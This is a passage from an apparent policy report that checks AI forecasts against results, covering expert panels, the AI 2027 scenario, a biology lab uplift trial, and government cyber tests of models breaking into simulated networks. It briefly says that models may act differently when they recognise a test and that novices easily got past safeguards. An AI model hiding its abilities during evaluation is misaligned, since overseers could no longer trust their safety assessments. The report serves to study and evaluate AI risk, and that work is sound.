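| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None, as OpenAI removed the category |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |

The three forecasts with results have Brier scores of 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12. Their average is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50 percent each time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill, but these results give no reason to think that well-informed people can predict a company's ratings a year ahead.

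A model was rated high for biological risk if it could either help an expert develop a new kind of threat or meaningfully help someone with basic training create a known one. Many respondents doubted that models would invent new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they also doubted that models would give beginners much help, and such help alone was enough for a high rating. Experts in a separate study of biological risk made a similar error.

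Still, a 30 percent forecast could have been useful. It is ample reason to start building a safeguard that takes a year to finish, but a company that prepares only for outcomes it considers more likely than not would have waited.

Few other scored forecasts concern a framework's own thresholds, partly because most frameworks describe their thresholds in long passages that leave the company to decide whether a model has met them. Outsiders could write a survey question with a date and a clear answer about OpenAI's first framework because it used short labels for its ratings and the company published them. Companies keep their internal forecasts private, and the estimates that the EU's Code calls for go to the AI Office.

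The wording of the frameworks also changes too often for forecasting questions based on it. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, four months into the forecast period, which left the question about persuasion with no answer. The main thresholds in the new version are High and Critical, so nobody could usefully repeat the questions about moving from low to medium.

Even a clear answer reflects a company's decision as well as a model's ability. Respondents had to guess how willing OpenAI would be to give itself a worse rating, and some overestimated its reluctance. A precautionary rating also counts as a "yes", whether or not the danger is real. The rating may still be the right thing to predict for someone planning safeguards, since it triggers the rules.

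### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

One-time surveys can't show how people respond to new evidence, so the Forecasting Research Institute set up a panel that it surveys every month. Its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes the panel as a way to map the full range of views. The members include computer scientists, economists and people from industry, along with superforecasters and a sample of the public.

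Most of the panel's questions have deadlines years away, but models have already exceeded some of the forecasts. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took a few weeks to reach 33 percent, and had done so by the time the organisers published the forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

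The size of that jump is open to question. As one reader commented under the post, the test set had only 15 problems, and a test that small can make steady progress look sudden. The previous leading models had each solved one problem, and GPT-5.2 solved five. But the earlier models had solved different problems, three in all, so the frontier as a whole had moved from three to five.

The panel's year-end forecast of time horizons was also nearly reached while the survey was still open. In April and May 2026, the organisers asked panellists to forecast the longest software task, measured in human working time, that a model would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. Experts forecast 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5, from a starting point of 1.5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. On May 8, METR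 published an estimate of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

METR's November figure of about 40 hours is for 50 percent reliability. Horizons at 80 percent reliability have tended to be four to six times shorter, which suggests roughly seven to ten hours, at least twice what the panel expected. Models may therefore already have reached eight hours at 80 percent reliability, which the median expert expected around 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028, and the median member of the public in 2037.

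In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored his own answers as a member of the panel. In 2025, he predicted that AI would solve 32 percent of FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, yet models reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. AI Digest's respondents had predicted the 2025 figure almost exactly many months earlier.

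Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He wasn't sure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought about scores in percentage points rather than on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large as one from 10 to 20. He corrected both habits by the end of 2025 and says his forecasts improved. He predicted that by the end of 2026 a model would complete tasks of about six hours with 80 percent reliability, which was well above the panel's forecast.

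These early results exaggerate how often the panel underestimates progress, because the first forecasts to be proven wrong will nearly always be those that were too low. If someone predicts a top score of 14 percent by the end of 2026, a score of 33 percent immediately shows that the forecast was too low. But if progress is slow, nobody can be sure that the forecast was too high until the year is over.

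The panel has changed its long-range views only modestly. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panel members will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The organisers define artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that does nearly all non-physical work better than a very good professional, at no more than five times the cost. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. The median superforecaster expects it in 2047.

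The organisers also repeated a question from mid-2025 about how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. These small increases could mean that they were slow to learn from their mistakes, or that they reasonably thought businesses would need decades to make use of the models even though benchmarks had risen faster than expected.

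The largest error in any survey was about mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would first solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7 percent.

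### Predictions by AI companies

Companies have made few scorable predictions about their own thresholds. The clearest is Anthropic's 2023 warning that its ASL-3 requirements might apply within a year or two. Anthropic activated them 20 months later. That is a good result for a forecast about models two generations away, but because the warning said only "might", a later date would not have proved it wrong.

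Company leaders have made bolder forecasts about AI in general. Todd finds that they were mostly the only group to overestimate progress, and only slightly. His rule of thumb is that what they predict will happen in six months will take six to 18 months. By that standard, they did better than superforecasters or academic experts.

Companies won't necessarily forecast their own thresholds well. A chief executive who is raising money benefits from predicting rapid progress, but a company has an incentive to predict slower progress when its forecast could delay the next release. Staff who work on unreleased models know things that outsiders don't, so ideally they would write down their estimates, with probabilities, before the test results come in.

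### The AI Futures Project is surprised

The AI Futures Project has published more predictions with dates and numbers than almost any other group. It is best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and progress then accelerates sharply.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reviewed the scenario's first nine months. They calculated that measurable progress was about 65 percent as fast as predicted, and later raised the figure to about 75 percent. Performance on SWE-bench Verified had reached 74.5 percent by mid-2025, below the predicted 85 percent, while OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted. They also judged that AI was speeding up research less than the scenario had assumed, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much it was helping in early 2025.

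Forecasters who grade their own predictions can choose generous comparisons, and that choice can change the result a lot. Lifland and Kokotajlo reported two figures for progress on the time horizon. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the group's original model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the curve the group had published, which contained an error.

By then the group had already published a new model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which predicted the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did. A significant reason was that the group now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

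The forecasts then moved back toward earlier dates. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the group's most aggressive forecaster, moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains that time horizons were growing faster than the group had thought. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut the horizon he considered necessary from three years of human work to one. By August, the group had reached similar dates with better methods, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they felt "somewhat more confident".

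On November 10, the group concluded from a METR estimate of Anthropic's progress that AI was already making models improve 1.7 times as fast as they historically had. In August, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the group's forecasting model had given a chance below 4 percent of reaching that level by November. If the conclusion is right, that forecast has a Brier score of at least 0.92. The acceleration would also have come five months earlier than in *AI 2027*, the scenario the group had been treating as too fast.

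*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) now forecasts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. The group defines this milestone as the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human team without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds of reaching it before 2029. The group also sees a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

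Their methods give a range of dates for the superhuman researcher. Extending the recent trend in models' research judgement gives July or September 2027, and extending the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, comes from rerunning the August model and keeping only the simulations that match the new estimate. Under Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than one in 25 matched. If the model was wrong about November because of its design, the few simulations that happened to match may be no better at predicting what comes next.

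Lifland and colleagues tested changes to the model's settings and structure to find out what had gone wrong. They describe this analysis as highly preliminary and say they could not reach strong conclusions. They were right to publish quickly and to admit these limits, but they replaced the August forecast before they understood why it had failed.

The forecast may have missed by less than they think. The 1.7 is an inference about causes inside one company, so it can't be looked up like a benchmark score. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that Anthropic probably also gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments, which would explain a good part of the speed-up. He doubts the productivity gains that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls. Using OpenAI researchers' answers about what they would give up to keep their AI tools, he calculates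 that AI makes overall progress only about 1.1 times as fast. He expects the true effect to be somewhat higher, but if it is close to that figure, the August model's forecast missed by little.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He worries that some people are overreacting, but he also thinks many forecasters were making a change they should have made months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal progress all along.

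### Does past accuracy show whom to trust?

There is little evidence so far that a company or regulator can get reliable AI forecasts by turning to the people who forecast best last time. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had excellent records in other fields but did worse than experts on questions about AI. Participants' accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later predicted benchmark results about equally well, and the small difference could easily be chance.

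Individual forecasters' accuracy hasn't lasted well either. Ajeya Cotra came third among AI Digest's 421 respondents, but in March 2026 she replaced her 24-hour forecast for the year's longest time horizon with a guess of more than 100 hours. METR's November estimate is between the two. The AI Futures Project also corrected its forecasts for predicting progress that was too fast, then found that the corrected forecasts were too slow. These are only two cases, but they suggest that a forecaster's latest correction may be as unreliable as the forecast it replaces.

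Selection bias makes all of these records harder to interpret. People who read a newsletter about rapid AI progress are likely to expect rapid progress, so they will look skilful in a fast year such as 2025 whatever their reasoning. Progress has been fast for almost all of the period since 2022, so we can't tell from these records who would notice a slowdown.

Hindsight also affects which forecasts people remember. Tournament organisers fix the questions in advance and have to report the inaccurate forecasts too. A writer who reviews old articles chooses which sentences count as predictions, and readers pay more attention to someone whose bold claim came true than to the many whose claims did not. AI Digest's table of results is therefore better evidence than any individual's reputation, even though it covers only one year.

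Combining many people's forecasts and comparing the result with a simple trend is probably the safest choice. The tournament's median forecast beat most of the individual forecasters, and none of them reliably beat the trend. Where the combined forecast and the trend disagree, a planner can ask what the forecasters know that the trend leaves out. Neither method would have given enough warning of progress on Cybench, so anyone using them to schedule safeguards against cyberattacks would have needed to allow for an error of about 20 points in a year.

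Forecasts about companies and governments deserve even less trust. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews a scenario for 2026 that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Its technical predictions mostly held up, including chatbots that reason in writing and then become agents. Its predictions about society, such as a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines, mostly did not. *AI 2027* likewise forecast that China would merge its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but they still compete with one another. This is a problem for Anthropic's promise to delay a model if no competitor is close behind, because even the forecasters with the best technical records have been poor at predicting what companies and governments will do.

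## Predictions of dangerous capabilities checked against results

Most of the forecasts scored so far concern general skills such as programming and mathematics. Frameworks set their strictest rules for narrower dangers, above all biological weapons and cyberattacks, and some predictions in both fields can now be checked against results. In the best-known cases, forecasters underestimated models' performance on tests and overestimated it in a real laboratory. Companies could plan for high test scores to come earlier than forecast and harm to come later if forecasters always erred this way, but if the pattern holds only in biology, such a plan could leave a company badly unprepared for cyberattacks.

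### A forecast for 2030, met in 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* presents estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. The institute asked them how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert said 0.3 percent, or about one such epidemic every 330 years.

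Participants then gave new estimates for 13 scenarios in which models had reached a particular level of ability. The median expert put the risk at 1.5 percent a year if a model could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory problems. The generalists gave similar answers.

Most participants expected models to match the best team only after 2030. The organisers then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that had helped create the test, and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the best team by April 2025, within months of the survey. Models had probably also reached another of the 13 levels, on long-form questions about biological threats.

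Part of this error may have come from misjudging how well people would perform. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the researchers measured the virologists' performance only after seeing the forecasts. Respondents therefore had to guess both how well a team of specialists would score and how fast models would improve. A respondent who expected the best team to score 80 percent would have chosen a late date even with an accurate view of AI progress.

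The forecast date was easy to check, but nobody will be able to check the risk estimates for a long time. If the annual risk is 0.3 percent, the chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97 percent. If the annual risk is 1.5 percent, the chance is still 86 percent, so ten years without one would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate.

The experts were fairly optimistic about safeguards. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median estimate fell to 0.4 percent if companies also both kept their model weights private and protected the models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

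### What the virology test measures

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions that combine text and images, according to *AI Safety Newsletter #52* from the Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations that led the test's development. Virologists with doctorates wrote the questions so that a web search would not give the answers. Expert virologists scored 22.1 percent on average, and o3 scored 43.8 percent. On questions matched to their own specialities, 94 percent of the virologists scored lower than o3.

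*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) evaluated 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. The best score on this test's text-only questions rose more than fourfold over that period.

The scores look low because the marking is strict. Each question lists between 4 and 10 statements, and the answer must identify all the true ones (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). If each question has six statements and errors are independent, someone who judges each statement correctly 78 percent of the time gets about 22 percent of the questions right, and someone who is correct 87 percent of the time gets about 43 percent. A model can therefore double an expert's score with a much smaller advantage on each statement.

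A high score shows that a model can answer a well-posed laboratory question at least as well as a specialist. That is a warning sign, since specialist advice used to be hard for an outsider to get. But the questions leave out explicitly hazardous material, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives one developer's results on the test, says the test measures knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability". A beginner also has to know what to ask, notice wrong answers, and carry out the advice by hand.

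### The laboratory trial

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, tested whether models help beginners do the physical work (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

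Participants worked without human help in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus often used in gene therapy. The researchers registered this outcome in advance, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had submitted them.

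Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) completed all three tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). But in the cell-growing task, 69 percent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked.

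Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned beforehand and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so models may instead have made success less likely.

The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the assembly task. Participants didn't always use the models well either, and 40 percent of those with access never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows what a technique looks like.

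So few participants completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing them. Some conditions made the work easier than a real attack, since participants received materials and a working laboratory that an attacker would have to obtain. Others made it harder. Participants had only four hours of training in using models and could not study the tasks at home. They also had only 156 hours in total, and a determined person with six months could practise far more.

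### What forecasters expected

Before the results were known, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted them. The table below shows their median forecasts, as reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues. It also shows the rates the trial's designers assumed when deciding how many people to recruit.

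| Source of estimate | Completing the core tasks with internet only | Completing them with internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Trial designers | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecast that 27 percent of the group with models would succeed was clearly wrong. That would have been about 21 people, and only four succeeded. The forecasters' medians also imply that models would make success 2.25 times as likely. The trial gives no sign of such an effect, but it was too small to rule one out, since its 95 percent interval for that ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62.

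Much of the forecasters' error came from misjudging how hard laboratory work is for beginners. The virologists gave the least accurate success rates, possibly because they find the techniques routine. But the ratio of their two medians implies that models would make success only 1.3 times as likely, which is closer to the pooled estimate of 1.4 than the superforecasters' figure of 2 was. This ratio is a crude measure, and there were only 17 virologists, but it suggests that the people who knew most about laboratories were not the most inclined to overestimate how much AI would help.

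The designers had also thought that beginners would find it difficult to grow cells without a mentor, but more than half of those working without AI models managed it.

The results changed the forecasters' views on epidemics only a little. When Parry and colleagues surveyed 65 of them again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

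The starting figure of 0.3 percent is surprising. By the time of this survey, o3 had already matched the virologists, and the experts in the earlier study had said that this would raise the risk to 1.5 percent. The two surveys had different respondents, and the later one used a slightly broader definition of an outbreak, which should have pushed the estimate up. Perhaps some respondents hadn't heard about the result, or perhaps the test seemed less alarming once a model had passed it and nothing had happened. Either way, a company shouldn't assume that experts will judge the risk as they said they would once a threshold is crossed.

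Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters what would happen if someone repeated the trial with newer models. The median forecast for the group with models was 7 percent in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030. These forecasts are hard to check with a trial of the same size, because 7 percent would be about five people, only one more than in 2025.

### Large gains on written biology tasks

Other beginners gained far more from models on tasks done on paper or on a computer. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the most involved. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval, 2.63 to 6.87). They also scored higher than experts without models on three of the four task sets where the researchers could compare the two groups. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty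 getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

The study has weaknesses. Only ten people, none with a scientific background, did the multiple-choice and short written tasks. Participants knew whether they had access to models, which could have affected how hard they tried. A few also found some of the questions and answers online.

These flaws probably don't explain a fourfold gain, and neither does a difference in the AI models, since both studies used models from mid-2025, including o3 and Claude Opus 4. The kind of work matters more. A novice can score well on a written task by copying the model's answer, but in a laboratory the novice still has to carry out the model's instructions.

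The hardest step also limits how many people can finish a laboratory project. If only one beginner in ten can assemble the DNA, no more than one in ten can complete all three core tasks, even if a model helps everyone grow cells perfectly. Models can therefore bring large gains on individual questions and modest gains on several steps without changing how many people finish.

It is less clear how long this will last. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices were not making full use of the models' abilities. If manual skill is the main obstacle in the laboratory, better models may help beginners only slowly. If the obstacle is that people don't know how to use models, success rates could rise quickly as they learn or as companies build easier tools. A researcher who worked on the trial leaves open, in an article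 for METR (2026), whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI outside them.

### Cybersecurity in 2026

In cybersecurity, measured progress was repeatedly faster than the trend had implied. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks models' time horizons on hacking tasks at 80 percent reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Horizons would grow nearly threefold in a year at the November rate and nearly sixfold at the February rate.

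Two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then beat both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* AISI does not present its trend as a prediction, and it could not tell whether these models were exceptions or the start of faster growth. It had also run out of difficult tasks. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt, even though AISI limited its computation. Without that limit, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon.

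AISI also simulates attacks on whole networks. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended company network from start to finish. AISI estimates that the 32-step exercise would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and the next best model completed half the steps on average.

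A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second network that no earlier model had completed. A company that tests an early version and releases a later one can therefore underestimate what the released model can do.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compares Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025, using about 15 benchmarks that mostly measure how well models turn known software flaws into working attacks. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

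Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws than earlier models. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May 2026 was 262 percent above the 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of them with the same budget. In curl, a widely used program that people had already checked with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw.

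By September, OpenAI had an even more capable model, GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for hacking ability, compares it with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks involving real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 percent on easy tasks and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any task in the top category.

AISI had meanwhile built harder networks with help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cybersecurity agency. The hardest had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both Astra models broke into it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reports that AISI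 had expected the test to last "for a lot longer".

The success rate on this network went from zero to 100 percent between one OpenAI model and a later one. A warning threshold of, say, 20 percent would have given no advance notice. Irregular's graded tasks are more useful for early warning because a model can improve on the easy ones before it manages the hard ones.

The December result has important limits. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup mistake gave the model a head start. Even so, the fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50 in computing, so an attacker could afford many failures.

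### From tests to real attacks

In June 2026, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the UK and the United States, warned that AI would transform cyber operations and that "the timeline is not years, it is months".

Three months later, defenders had reacted more visibly than attackers. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On November 3, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that the head of the NCSC predicted an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, and that experts had still not seen a rise in exploitation to match the rise in flaws discovered.

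On November 24, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that the attackers were using familiar weaknesses and that AI was making attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The two November statements may both be right, because attackers may have begun to use AI for attacks they would have made anyway, and organisations often report incidents weeks after they happen.

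The June warning therefore looks roughly right about timing, but it can't be scored numerically because it didn't specify how many more attacks would count as a transformation.

### Does one pattern fit all the cases?

The table shows how well the main biology and cybersecurity cases, and two from AI Digest's survey, fit the idea that forecasters underestimate test scores and overestimate real-world effects.

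| Prediction | Result | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Models match the best virology team after 2030 | Matched by April 2025 | Yes |
| AISI's hardest network resists models for much longer | Two models broke in on every completed run | Yes |
| 27% of beginners with models complete three laboratory tasks | 5% | Yes, but forecasters also expected too much of beginners without models |
| Models score 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025 | 80.9% | No, the score was lower than expected |
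| Three AI companies reach $16 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2025 | $30.4 billion | No, the real-world effect was larger than expected |
| AI transforms cyber operations within months of June 2026 | Record numbers of fixes, then more AI-assisted attacks | Unclear |

The evidence about test scores is fairly strong, since most of the surprises in programming, mathematics and hacking were in the same direction, and forecasters can explain the exception, SWE-bench Verified. The evidence about real-world effects is much weaker. Only the laboratory trial measured a dangerous real-world skill against a numerical forecast, and part of the forecast's error had nothing to do with AI. Forecasters greatly underestimated revenue, which is a real-world effect but not a harmful one. They also thought OpenAI was unlikely to raise its biological risk rating in 2025, although that rating was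 the company's judgement and not a measured effect.

The difference between biology and cybersecurity matters more than a general rule about forecasters. A hacker's target is software, so a model that succeeds in a realistic test needs little human skill to succeed in a real attack, except to get past active defenders. Even with excellent virology advice from a model, someone still has to grow the cells. So the delay between a high score and a real effect should be shorter for cyberattacks, and a company that generalized from the laboratory trial to cyberattacks would probably prepare too late.

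Better measurements of human performance would also improve the forecasts. In biology, forecasters had little evidence about how well teams of virologists or unaided beginners would do, and they made large errors about both. The trial has now measured a baseline for beginners, which METR says was previously a major point of disagreement.

### Thresholds written in terms of harm

Many frameworks define a threshold by the effect a model could have on the world, such as giving a beginner substantial help in making a weapon. A high test score can invalidate an argument that a model is safe, as it did for Anthropic in biology, but it can't establish that the model has crossed such a threshold.

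A trial measures the effect more directly, but small trials give imprecise estimates. In an example from the Carnegie Endowment primer, a model is dangerous if it gives a determined amateur more than a 10 percent chance of success. The trial's four successes among 77 people are consistent with a true rate of about 1 to 13 percent, so a company could not have been confident that the rate was below 10 percent, even for the harmless tasks it used. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 10 percent at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 430 people in each group.

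Trials are also slow and expensive. This one cost $1.9 million and required a team of four for more than a year. Companies released four new frontier models while it was running, and the results appeared six months after it ended. METR suggests running large trials about twice a year and using benchmarks in between. It says this makes sense only if a company can tighten its safeguards after a release, which is impossible once anyone can download the weights. It also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed.

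Cybersecurity thresholds are easier to test but may describe the wrong danger. OpenAI's Critical level concerns attacks on well-defended systems, but the attacks the NCSC reported in November used known weaknesses, and the attackers' tools included cheap open models. AISI found earlier in the year that leading open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. Models well below the Critical level can therefore increase harm if enough organisations have left old flaws unrepaired. A company that forecasts only when its best model will defeat the strongest defences would miss this increase.

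## Decisions taken when tests were inconclusive

Large trials are slow, so companies often have to make decisions based on weaker evidence. In four cases between May 2025 and August 2026, a company restricted a model or slowed its development without first establishing that the model had crossed a threshold.

### Why a test can leave the question open

The *System Card* (2025) that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes two kinds of safety test. Rule-out tests are easy, and a model that fails them is clearly not dangerous. Rule-in tests are hard and usually involve people attempting a task with the model's help. A model that passes the rule-out tests but not the rule-in tests could be on either side of the threshold. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests, which become less useful as models improve.

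A higher score on the Virology Capabilities Test couldn't settle whether Claude Opus 4 needed stronger safeguards. Anthropic's threshold was the average score of expert virologists, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already exceeded it, and Anthropic had released that model with only its ordinary safeguards. OpenAI had the same difficulty with a set of 350 virology questions, on which even the older GPT-4o beat the average human score of 40 percent.

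Testers may also fail to draw out what a model can do. SecureBio tested ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI system that can browse the web and run programs, through the ordinary ChatGPT product. During two of the tests, the product apparently changed, and the agent began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of working through long chains of searches and calculations. *ChatGPT Agent*, OpenAI's system card for the product, reports that the agent's scores on those questions fell below those of the older o3, so anyone who saw only those results would have concluded that the new system was weaker.

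Scores also depend on how many attempts the testers count. On questions about engineering harmless organisms, Opus 4 averaged 0.45 out of 1, but its best answers from 30 attempts averaged 0.81. Anthropic prefers the lower figure because an attacker could not tell which of the 30 answers was right. That is reasonable in biology, but the same choice would understate the danger of cyberattacks, where an attacker quickly learns whether an attempt worked.

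A model that recognises it is being tested may behave differently. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) warns that developers may increasingly have to consider abilities that make the assessments unreliable.

Finally, a test may measure something other than what the threshold describes. Anthropic's biological threshold covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain a biological weapon and use it. No company can test this directly, so Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring such a weapon. People with only basic internet resources scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63 percent, or 2.53 times as much, though everyone made critical errors.

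In its analysis, Anthropic had treated a ratio of up to 2.8 as acceptable and a ratio of 5 as a significant additional risk. But each average had a margin of error of 13 points. If both were wrong by that much in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3, a range that includes both limits. The trial also could not have produced a ratio of 5 without a weaker comparison group, because perfect plans would have scored only four times the 25 percent that people scored with the internet alone. Anthropic also had an alternative limit in raw scores, but the company called written trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real attempts.

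### Scoring a forecast against an unclear result

When tests are inconclusive, nobody can properly score the forecasts made before them. Suppose AI Digest had asked its respondents whether any model could give a beginner meaningful help with a weapon, instead of asking about OpenAI's biological rating, and they had still answered 30 percent. Their forecast would get a Brier score of 0.49 if a model could and 0.09 if none could, and OpenAI's evidence did not settle which was true.

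Inconclusive tests also make forecasts hard to check. If one forecaster predicted that models would be able to help people make biological weapons by mid-2025 and another predicted 2028, both could still be right. Forecasters therefore get little feedback on one of the dangers for which companies most need a reliable date.

### Anthropic activates ASL-3, May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 under ASL-2, its baseline level of protection, although it had noticed some improvement on tests that stand in for biological weapons work. After the release, it decided to give its next top model ASL-3 protections even if it had not established a need for them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company wanted to have the protections ready before it needed them and to start improving them early.

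The next top model was Opus 4. The table shows some of the evidence Anthropic had when it decided.

| Test | Anthropic's criterion | Result for Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-day planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8 times the score with the internet alone | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules out the danger, above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72%, with five attempts at each |
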